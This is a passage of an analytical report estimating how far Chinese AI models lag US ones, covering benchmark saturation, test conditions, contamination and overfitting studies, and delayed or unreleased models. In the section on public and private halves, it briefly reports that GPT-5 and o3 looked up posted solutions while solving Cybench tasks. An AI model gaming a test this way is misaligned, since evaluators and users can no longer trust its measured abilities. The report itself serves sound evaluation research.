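Arena's ratings have no natural zero either. On the usual scale for such ratings, Kimi K3's 48-point lead over Fable 5 means voters should prefer Kimi K3's web page about 57% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the lead from 2.9% to 1.8% without changing any votes. If Stanford's 2.7% compares ratings of this kind, it has the same problem.

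A larger percentage gap can also go with a shorter lag. Kimi K3 is 5% behind Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index and 3.2% behind on the ECI, yet its lag is about three times as long on the ECI. The lag in months depends on when US models passed the Chinese model's score, which can't be worked out from the percentage alone.

The choice of benchmark can also affect whether the gap appears to grow or shrink. In June, the gap fell by a third on the measure Bloomberg Intelligence used, which it linked partly to GLM-5.2, a model that had led a ranking for agentic coding. On the ECI, the gap between the two countries' best models grew slightly that month, from 8.2 to 8.9 points. Fable 5 raised the US record, but GLM-5.2 did not raise the Chinese record because Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max had scored 1.5 points higher in May. The ECI gap narrowed to 5.2 points only when Kimi K3 came out in July.

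Percentage gaps also tend to shrink as benchmarks saturate. Suppose that one model is always one unit more capable than another, on the S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, with a slope of 1. As both improve, their scores on the same benchmark change as follows:

| Stage | Stronger model | Weaker model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both far below the benchmark's difficulty | 5% | 2% | 3 points |
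| Weaker model at the benchmark's difficulty | 73% | 50% | 23 points |
| Both far above the benchmark's difficulty | 98% | 95% | 3 points |

The difference in capability is the same in every row, and so is the lag if the frontier advances at a steady pace. But someone looking only at the scores would think the follower fell far behind and then almost caught up.

CAISI's three mathematics tests are saturated, meaning that top models score too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them well. On SMT 2025, a set of 58 advanced high-school problems, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.0%. The two models were about 1 and 2 points apart on the other two tests. On harder material, Mythos Preview was far ahead of GLM-5.2, by 90% to 75% on SWE-bench Verified and by 66% to 39% on a set of cybersecurity problems. Including the three mathematics tests in a simple average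 therefore makes the two models look closer than they are.

The size of the gap in mathematics depends on the benchmark. Chinese models have caught up on competition problems for school students, where scores are already close to the maximum, but Kimi K3 solved less than half as many of the hardest FrontierMath problems as the best US models. To guard against saturation, Epoch includes a model in a subject-specific index only if it scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that subject.

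### Reasoning effort and test conditions

Reasoning models can spend more or less computation on a question, so one model can have several scores. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day in April 2026. The Pro version spends more computation on each answer and scores 3 points higher on the ECI, a difference equal to more than two and a half months of progress at the frontier.

Kimi K3's lag depends on whether Pro versions of US models count. The first US model with a higher ECI was GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives a lag of 4.4 months. The standard GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower than Kimi K3, so without Pro versions the first US model with a higher score would be GPT-5.5, and the lag would fall to 2.8 months. Including Pro versions makes sense for dating when US companies first had a capability, but a customer comparing standard products would have reason to leave them out.

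Moonshot ran all its own tests of Kimi K3 at maximum effort. The LessWrong post *On Kimi K3* argued that these tests typically used many more tokens than similar tests of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Kimi K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practice. It estimated an overall lag of at least four months, with a median guess of six. scaling01 likewise thinks the ECI understates the lag because it ignores how efficiently a model reasons.

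Cost figures only partly support this. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. It also used 21% fewer output tokens than its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, and scored 13 points higher. Artificial Analysis's follow-up post *Kimi K3* reports that on a separate test of long office tasks, the model came second only to Fable 5, but took nearly an hour per task and cost more than Opus 4.8. Prices also reflect a company's margins, so they are an imperfect guide to how much computation a model uses.

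A lag calculated from each model's best score leaves out cost, and a comparison at equal cost would give a different result again. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis index, 13 points below Kimi K3, but cost $0.04 per task.

Scores on agent tasks also depend on the "harness", the software that passes a model's instructions to other programs and returns the results. Moonshot usually ran Kimi K3 in its own harness, Kimi Code, and the US models in their developers' harnesses. That may be fair if each model works best in its own harness, but differences in scores then partly reflect differences between harnesses. On one test, Moonshot reported the best score that anyone had obtained for each rival model in any harness, which puts Kimi K3 at a disadvantage.

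Safeguards can lower a US model's score too. When Moonshot ran SWE Marathon, a set of long programming tasks, Fable 5 had "fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks, and Moonshot warned that these may have lowered the model's score. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. UK AISI and CAISI avoided this by testing US models with system-level safeguards switched off. Their results are therefore better evidence of what US companies can build, while Moonshot's are closer to what a customer would get.

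CAISI tries to keep conditions equal by giving models the same token budget, such as 500,000 weighted tokens for each SWE-bench Verified task and a million for some longer ones. It says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its token budget, instructions and harness. The equal limit puts models that need more tokens to reach an answer at a disadvantage, because they are more likely to run out.

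The wording of a prompt can also change the measured gap between US and Chinese models. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with Z.ai's recommended prompt, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without that prompt, GLM-5.2's results were 5 to 10% lower, a larger change than any difference between GLM-5.2 and the leading US models on these tests.

### The dispute over CAISI's tests

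CAISI's estimates are useful because the agency runs the models itself, but its neutrality is open to question. It is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls on chips for China. The headline of its 2025 press release on DeepSeek included the words "Shortcomings and Risks", and the release compared models on security, censorship and adoption as well as performance. Some of CAISI's tests are not public, so DeepSeek and independent researchers cannot repeat them.

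The non-public tests make a difference. Seven of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro are public:

| Public benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% |
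| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 46% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the seven benchmarks. Judged by those four alone, it would be level with Opus 4.6, which was released less than three months earlier. That gap is close to the two months implied by DeepSeek's own selection of benchmarks. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores lower on both non-public benchmarks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, where the differences are larger than on most of the public ones.

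CAISI replies that it committed to its overall suite beforehand and did not choose benchmarks according to the results. But a suite fixed in advance can still favour one side. CAISI gave cybersecurity and abstract reasoning a fifth of the weight each, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was weak in both. Another evaluator could reasonably have included vision or office work instead. CAISI also changed its own selection within about two months. Its July table for GLM-5.2 has no abstract reasoning test and adds ExploitBench.

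The four wins are weaker evidence than they look, because three came on nearly saturated mathematics tests and the fourth was by two points. CAISI made its tests fairer to the Chinese models by running each with its developer's recommended settings and by reproducing some of the developers' published scores to rule out errors in its set-up.

Results from outside the US government mostly support CAISI's. Epoch AI chose its benchmarks independently. On its index, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores within a point of GPT-5 and almost 6 points below Opus 4.6, and GLM-5.2 scores about a point below GPT-5.2, the model CAISI considered similar to it. If CAISI's suite were strongly biased against Chinese models, its rankings should differ more from Epoch's. Both could still be wrong in the same direction if they share public benchmarks that Chinese developers have trained for, but that would make the true lag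 longer than CAISI's estimate.

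## Held-out and fresh tests of overfitting

Most of the benchmarks used to measure the capability lag are public, so developers can train on their questions. If Chinese developers do this more than US ones, published estimates of the lag are too short. Tests with new or secret questions show clear overfitting in several small models from both countries. The evidence on the leading Chinese models is thinner, and suggests that overfitting makes the lag look perhaps one or two months shorter than it is.

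### Three reasons for a low score on a private test

If a model does well on a public benchmark but badly on a private one that tests the same skill, one possible reason is contamination, meaning that the public questions were in its training data. Language models are trained on huge numbers of web pages, including code repositories that contain benchmark problems and their solutions. Developers often remove documents that share long runs of words with a benchmark, but this can miss reworded copies.

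A developer can also raise a model's benchmark score by more than its underlying skill without training it on the test questions. It can train the model on thousands of similar problems, or train several versions and release the one that scores best. scaling01 suggests that Chinese models may have risen quickly on the Artificial Analysis index partly because the skills it tests are publicly visible and easy to train with reinforcement learning.

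The private test may also just be harder. In tests by CAISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 79% on the private questions of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 0.43% on the next version, which places models in unfamiliar interactive environments. Both sets of questions were private, so secrecy can't explain the drop.

Kimi K3's cybersecurity results also suggest that it scores low because the tasks are hard. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, it was far behind the leading US models even on ExploitBench, which is public. Those models took over the target program in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none. The evaluators also tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which was apparently the private part of their evaluation. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading US models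 reached step 28.5. Since Kimi K3 was also far behind on the public test, keeping tasks private is probably not the main reason for its low scores.

### Comparing two matched tests

Researchers can largely rule out difficulty by writing a new test that matches the old one in subject, format and difficulty. A model that has really learned the skill should do about equally well on both. For a comparison between countries, the important quantity is how much more the Chinese model drops than the US one:

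extra drop = (*p*_C − *n*_C) − (*p*_U − *n*_U)

Here *p* is the score on the public test and *n* the score on the new one, with C for the Chinese model and U for the US model.

For example, suppose both models score 80% on the public test, but on the new test the Chinese model scores 68% and the US model 76%. The Chinese model drops 12 points and the US model 4, so the extra drop is 8 points. The 4 points that both models lost could mean the new test is slightly harder, or that both developers overfitted equally. Neither would affect the lag much, because it would shift both countries' scores by similar amounts.

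The models being compared should have similar public scores, because a harder test doesn't lower every model's score by the same number of points. On the S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, making a test one unit harder would lower a score of 95% to 88% and a score of 75% to 52%. The weaker model would lose three times as many points without any overfitting. Comparing the best US model with a weaker Chinese one on a hard private test can therefore make the Chinese model look overfitted.

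How closely the new test should resemble the old one depends on what the researcher wants to detect. A close copy is good at detecting leaked questions, but it can miss training aimed at the benchmark's style, because such training also raises scores on the copy. A test of the same skill in a different format can detect both, but it is harder to match to the original's difficulty.

### GSM1k, a rewritten school mathematics test

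The best-known matched test is GSM1k, from the US data company Scale AI. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a check on GSM8k, a public set of school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Human writers saw three GSM8k problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed a given number of steps, and they were not allowed to use language models.

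Other workers solved each problem written for GSM1k without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 passed all the checks. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems, so the new test was not harder.

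The table gives the drop from GSM8k to GSM1k for the main model families, using the standard prompt. A negative number means a model did better on GSM1k, the new test.

| Model family | Country | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Yi (01.AI) | China | 3.5 to 8.0 |
| Phi (Microsoft) | US | 1.1 to 6.3 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | US | 1.1 to 6.2 |
| Mistral and Mixtral (Mistral AI) | France | −0.1 to 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (OpenAI) | US | −1.2 to 0.9 |
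| Claude (Anthropic) | US | −2.2 to 0.9 |
| Gemini (Google) | US | −3.8 to 0.6 |

The Chinese model Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, from 43.7% to 35.7%. Meta's CodeLlama-34b-Instruct had almost the same public score, 42.6%, but fell 3.5 points less, to 38.1%.

The study included few Chinese models, and the result for one of them, DeepSeek's deepseek-math-7b-rl, depends on the prompt. With the standard prompt, it scored 3 points higher on the new test than on GSM8k, but with an alternative prompt it scored 6 points lower. The standard prompt seems to have suited the model badly, since it scored only 19% on GSM8k with that prompt and 76% with the alternative.

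Leaked questions explain only part of the drops. Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8k, assuming that models assign a higher probability to text they have seen. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger drops in score, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfitted models assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and those scores may have passed on information about GSM8k solutions without the trained model seeing the questions.

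The strongest models of 2024 scored almost as well on the new problems as on the old ones. Mistral AI's largest model also showed no drop, though most of its smaller ones did. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had kept leaked questions out of the training data for its largest model alone, so they concluded that a sufficiently capable model can solve new problems of this difficulty even if it has seen the old ones. Overfitting on school arithmetic is therefore weak evidence about the leading Chinese models of 2026, although the same problem could arise on tests that are hard for them.

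### Qwen2.5 and memorised questions

More direct evidence of contamination comes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models of 2024. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first part of a mathematics problem and checked whether they could write the rest word for word. One problem is to count the integers *n* greater than 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly and then answered it correctly. Given the same words, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B wrote a different question.

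The researchers repeated this on several tests, including two that appeared after Qwen2.5. The table gives the share of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60% of the text:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
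| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AMC and AIME are US school math competitions. The fall to zero on the two newest tests is strong evidence of contamination, because a general ability to guess how problems end would have worked on them too. The low result on MinervaMath suggests that contamination affected some public tests much more than others.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of each question. That figure doesn't measure how much contamination inflated the model's score, because it might have solved many of those problems anyway if it had seen them in full for the first time.

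Wu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to look for the effect of memorisation on performance. They gave each answer a 50% chance of a reward, instead of rewarding correct answers as is normal. This should teach a model nothing about mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved noticeably on MATH-500, while a Llama model of similar size did not.

To test whether this came from memorised answers or mathematical ability, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards reliably improved performance on these problems, but random rewards did not. Their explanation is that random rewards had helped the model recall answers it had memorised from MATH-500.

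The same experiment also showed that Qwen2.5 had real ability. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better on the new problems than the best of 16 attempts it had made before training. The Llama model did not surpass its own earlier best. Qwen2.5 was probably still the stronger model in mathematics, even though contamination had inflated its scores on old tests.

The main results are for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the flagships used to measure the lag between the countries. Wu and colleagues found similar memorisation in the later Qwen3 series. But Llama was the only US family they compared with Qwen, and the companies behind the leading US models may also have had test questions leak into their training data.

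A broader comparison found heavy overfitting in one Chinese and one US model family. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) estimated how far public benchmarks overstate models' ability. The overestimates were largest for Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi, at more than 100% on one measure.

### The same contest a year later

Annual contests provide a ready-made pair of tests. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 new problems each year, across two papers. People did slightly better in 2025 than in 2024, so the newer problems do not seem to have been harder. Artificial Analysis tested models on both years, which allows several comparisons between Chinese and US models with similar scores on the older problems:

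| Chinese model | 2024 → 2025 | US model | 2024 → 2025 | Extra drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.3% → 76.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7% → 87.7% | 12 points |
| MiniMax-M1 | 84.7% → 61.0% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.3% → 73.3% | 15 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.0% → 82.0% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.3% → 73.3% | −7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2% → 26.0% | GPT-4.1 | 43.7% → 34.7% | 4 points |

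In three of the four pairs, the Chinese model's score dropped more. The exception was Qwen3-235B, even though researchers had found memorised questions in Qwen models. This comparison is better evidence than GSM1k on whether overfitting affects the lag, because DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B were among the best Chinese models of their time.

The evidence is still weak. The test has only 30 problems a year, so an extra drop of 12 points amounts to fewer than four problems. Two other evaluators also found a smaller difference. In results from the research group GAIR, Chinese models lost 19% of their 2024 score on average and Western models lost 16%. In results from the testing company Vals AI, both lost about 11%. The three evaluators tested different sets of models.

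Most of the models in the table also came out after the February 2025 contest, so their developers could have trained on both sets of problems. A model that had seen the 2025 problems would show only a small drop and look less overfitted than it was. Some of the 2025 problems also closely resembled older ones already on the web.

Chinese and US models have since scored almost equally on several contests. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% on problems from the 2025 Stanford Math Tournament when CAISI tested it late that year, compared with 92% for GPT-5. By spring 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had reached 96% on the same problems and GPT-5.5 had reached 99%. But by then the problems were about a year old and no longer a fresh test, and both scores were close to the maximum.

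DeepSeek-V4-Pro's near-parity with Claude Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond is even weaker evidence. GPT-5.5 scores higher than both, at 96%, and developers in both countries have been able to train on the questions since they became public in 2023.

### ARC-AGI-2

Private tests from 2026 cover much stronger models, but most have no matching public test. The gap between US and Chinese models is largest on ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the model has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. No Chinese model scored above 12% on the benchmark's "semi-private" set in results from March 2026.

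DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April, did far better. CAISI measured its score at 46%, compared with 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. CAISI averages scores over tasks differently from the official results, so the two sets of figures are not exactly comparable, but this is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

The 17-point gap to Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2 is much larger than the gap of a point or two on most of the public science and mathematics tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may be overfitted to those public tests, but it may instead be worse at abstract puzzles, or DeepSeek may have trained it less for this format. The benchmark's designers publish practice tasks that, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), are meant to teach all the basic concepts the hidden tasks require. A developer can therefore raise its score by training its model on the practice tasks, even if no hidden tasks have leaked.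 If US companies did more of this training, the gap overstates their lead in general reasoning.

CAISI warns that a limited number of third parties may have had access to the "semi-private" questions. Evaluators have to send their questions to a company's servers to test a closed model, but they can run an open-weight model on their own servers. In its July 2026 evaluation, CAISI tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services and ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled, so any leak through testing would be more likely to help US developers. Scale AI also had to send GSM1k to outside companies, though it believed that they do not normally train on such data.

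### PortBench

PortBench comes closer to a matched comparison, because the same evaluator also ran a public test of software engineering. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. The score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes. The table compares it with SWE-bench Verified, using results from CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2:

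| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% | 34 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% | 26 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% | 10 points |

The two Chinese models look overfitted when compared with Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, is 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public test and 16 points behind on the private one. But it shows no extra drop compared with GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller US model that has almost the same public score and does no better on PortBench.

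GPT-5.4 mini might itself be unusually overfitted, so this result does not rule out overfitting in DeepSeek. But it shows that a large difference between the two tests is not unique to Chinese models. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the public test, but only about one point higher on PortBench.

Among US models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 beats OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified but trails it by 17 points on PortBench. Anthropic may have trained more for the public test, or OpenAI's models may be better at translating programs. Either explanation could also apply to the comparison with Chinese models. The PortBench scores are also imprecise, by about 5 points either way for the two Chinese models.

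### Public and private halves of one benchmark

A benchmark's designers can avoid much of this ambiguity by dividing one set of tasks in two and publishing only half. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) did this with 1,000 tasks in which models use real software tools, 500 of them public and 500 private. Most models did better on the public half, by the following amounts:

| Developer or group | Public score minus private score |
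|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8.4 points |
| Google | 5.2 points |
| Anthropic | 4.8 points |
| Open-source models | 3.8 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.8 points |

Kimi K2.5 was the only model to do better on the private half than on the public half. If Chinese developers overfitted more, it should have a larger gap between its public and private scores than the US models. The public tasks may be slightly easier, which would explain why almost every model did better on them, but not why the gap was 9 points larger for OpenAI than for Kimi K2.5.

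*MCP-Atlas* treats the pattern as a reason for further checks, not as evidence that OpenAI's models had memorised the tasks, because the comparison covers few models. The difference between a model's two scores also has a margin of error, which is roughly 6 points either way with 500 tasks in each half and scores near 50%.

*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, found almost no difference between results on its public and private halves. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the two halves had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model stood out as better on the public half. This rules out large gains from memorising the public questions, but it may be weak evidence about older benchmarks. If the public half was as new as the benchmark itself, developers had hardly any time to train on it.

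Models can also inflate their scores by finding leaked answers during a test. CAISI checked records of models with internet access solving Cybench, a public set of cybersecurity problems. It found that two US models had looked up posted solutions, GPT-5 in three cases and o3 in one. It found no such cases for the other models it checked, including DeepSeek's R1 models and Alibaba's QwQ.

### How many months overfitting could add

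CAISI's capability scale, on which 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task, offers a way to convert an extra drop into a rough number of months. At the US frontier's recent pace of about 460 points in eight and a half months, tripling the odds takes about 3.7 months. If *R* is the factor by which the Chinese model's odds fell more than the US model's, then

months = 3.7 × ln(*R*) / ln(3)

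In the earlier example, the Chinese model fell from 80% to 68%, which cut its odds from 4 to 2.1, a factor of 1.88. The US model fell from 80% to 76%, which cut its odds by a factor of 1.26. *R* is therefore 1.88 / 1.26 = 1.49, which equals 1.3 months. An extra drop of 8 points can look serious on a benchmark but add little to the lag.

The table applies the formula to the pairs above. A negative number means that the US model dropped more.

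| Tests | Chinese model | US model | *R* | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k and GSM1k | Yi-6B-Chat | CodeLlama-34b-Instruct | 1.16 | 0.5 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.39 | 2.9 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | MiniMax-M1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.09 | 2.5 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | −1.3 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1 | 1.26 | 0.8 |
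| SWE-bench Verified and PortBench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.93 | −0.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified and PortBench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.44 | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified and PortBench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 | 3.01 | 3.7 |

The four AIME pairs average 1.2 months, and the three PortBench comparisons average 1.6 months. The highest figure, 3.7 months, comes from comparing DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the US model that did best on PortBench relative to its public score, so it is closer to an upper limit than to a typical value.

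These are this report's own estimates. For simplicity, they assume that all the tests are equally good at separating strong models from weak ones, that the frontier's recent pace also applies to older models, and that overfitting is equally strong on every benchmark. A combined index includes some private tests and some on which nobody has overfitted, so the effect on the overall lag would be smaller.

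Other evidence could support a larger correction. METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models could complete software tasks of similar length, at a 50% success rate, to frontier models from late 2024. That is a lag of roughly six months, compared with about three months for the best Chinese model on the ECI in July 2025. METR's newer results, Time Horizon 1.1, included no Chinese models when the forum user louismegatron analysed them in April 2026.

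Kimi K3 also has a longer lag on FrontierMath, whose problems are mostly private, than on the ECI (more than seven months compared with between four and five). OpenAI funded the benchmark and has had access to many of its problems, so the test is not fully held out for that company. But The Decoder reported that Anthropic models were also among those scoring close to 90% on the hardest problems, so OpenAI's access is unlikely to explain the gap.

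Neither result measures overfitting alone, because both tests cover skills in which Chinese models are relatively weak. Chinese models also tend to trail in software engineering on public tests. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 56% on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5 scored 63%, even though Kimi was slightly ahead in the Stanford contest. Private tests of difficult software and mathematics would therefore show a longer lag than a broad index even without overfitting.

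A correction of one or two months would raise Kimi K3's lag on the ECI from between four and five months to between five and seven, and the largest correction in the table would raise it to eight or nine. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* argues that the model does better on benchmarks than in practice, which is consistent with a correction in this direction.

Even that is far below the compute lag of roughly three years. Overfitting could explain the whole difference only if Kimi K3 were about as capable as GPT-4 and its ECI were therefore about 30 points too high. This is very hard to believe, because Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts. Human experts would need about 20 hours for the attack, and only four publicly released closed models had completed it in earlier tests by UK AISI and CAISI.

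## Release dates and unreleased models

Analysts date both lags from the day a model becomes public, because that is usually the only date they know. Developers finish their models earlier and often use them internally first. If US companies wait longer than Chinese ones before releasing a model, the published lag is too short:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + US delay − Chinese delay

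Suppose a Chinese model comes out five months after the US model it matches. If the US company held its model back for three months and the Chinese company for one, the real lag is seven months. Equal delays would cancel out. A two-month correction makes little difference to a compute lag of three years, but it adds 40% to a capability lag of five months.

### Three dates for Claude Mythos Preview

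Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a well-documented example of a long delay. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, became generally available on 9 June.

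These dates do not all refer to the same model. Anthropic may have improved the February version before April, and Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 as a configuration of a new model. The dates still show how much the lag depends on the starting date.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July, did not match Mythos Preview. Epoch AI later gave Kimi K3 an ECI of 157.3, while scaling01 estimated 161 for Mythos Preview. The lag measured to Kimi K3's announcement date is therefore a minimum. The last column uses scaling01's projection that Chinese models will reach 161 on 7 March 2027.

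| Starting point | Minimum lag on 16 July 2026 | Lag if a Chinese model matches it on 7 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use (24 February) | 4.7 months | 12.4 months |
| Restricted launch (7 April) | 3.3 months | 11.0 months |
| General model of the same class (9 June) | 1.2 months | 8.9 months |

The delay does not affect Kimi K3's backward-looking lag, which starts with the release of GPT-5.4 Pro, so the relevant delay is how long OpenAI held back that model. Mythos Preview will affect the backward-looking lag only once a Chinese model reaches its level.

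Even then, the effect on the ECI may be small. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on 23 April, scores just under 162 in Epoch's September data. If the estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview is right, a generally available US model matched it within about two weeks of its announcement. The comparison is rough, because scaling01 made that estimate when Fable 5's score was 2.5 points lower than in September. The delay probably matters more for cybersecurity, where Mythos Preview did much better than the standard GPT-5.5 in CAISI's tests.

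### Stronger models inside US companies

Both companies have since held back other models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better than its predecessors at many internal tasks. The improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but its staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, so an unreleased model can still help a company build the next one.

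OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra that month after finding that it posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Tests of a model's public version can therefore miss some of its abilities.

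The strongest report of a hidden lead is Mills (2026), published in *Scoop* on 24 November. More than two dozen sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the report, the companies had struggled to make these models safe enough to release, and employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

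The sources gave no benchmark scores, so "far more powerful" cannot be converted into months. There is some public evidence of what the models can do, though. Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and that formal verification, in which a computer checks every step, confirmed the proof.

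If US companies stopped releasing their best models, the public frontier would stop advancing. Chinese models could then reduce the measured lag to zero even while the gap between internal models grew. scaling01 argued in July that Kimi K3's apparent catch-up was mostly an effect of this kind, and that nobody would be talking about a catch-up if Anthropic and OpenAI had released the models they had presumably finished training. That is plausible, but scaling01 had no completion dates or scores for those models.

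Government reviews and safety testing can also delay US releases. The White House runs a voluntary 30-day review of new models, and Moonshot did not submit Kimi K3 for it, according to *On Kimi K3*. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the US could add about a month to the real lag. That would raise Kimi K3's lag on the ECI from 4.4 to 5.4 months.

### Delays and closed models in China

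Nobody outside the companies can measure the gap between the two countries' internal models, because that would require running the same tests on unreleased models from both countries and knowing when each model was finished. Anthropic published a date for its internal use of Mythos Preview, but no Chinese developer seems to have done the same for any of its models.

Some signs suggest that Chinese companies release models soon after finishing them. Kimi K3's training data reportedly runs to early 2026, so Moonshot cannot have held back the finished model for much more than half a year, and the delay was probably far shorter. *On Kimi K3* also argues that DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 as soon as it could, leaving known faults to be fixed in a later version. Neither point is strong evidence of what unreleased models Chinese companies have now.

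Many Chinese models come out in stages, so they have more than one possible release date. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, 11 days after announcing the model, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). CAISI and Epoch AI date DeepSeek-V4-Pro to April, but that release was a preview. DeepSeek said on 31 July that the official version was still to come, according to Liu's *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (2026).

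*科技要闻｜科技周回顾（11.2～11.6）* (高, 2026) reports that Tencent launched its Hy4 model on 4 November and said it would publish the weights soon, with particular attention to cybersecurity and biological risks. Other models are never released for download. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max as available only through Alibaba's service, so a comparison limited to open-weight models would leave it out.

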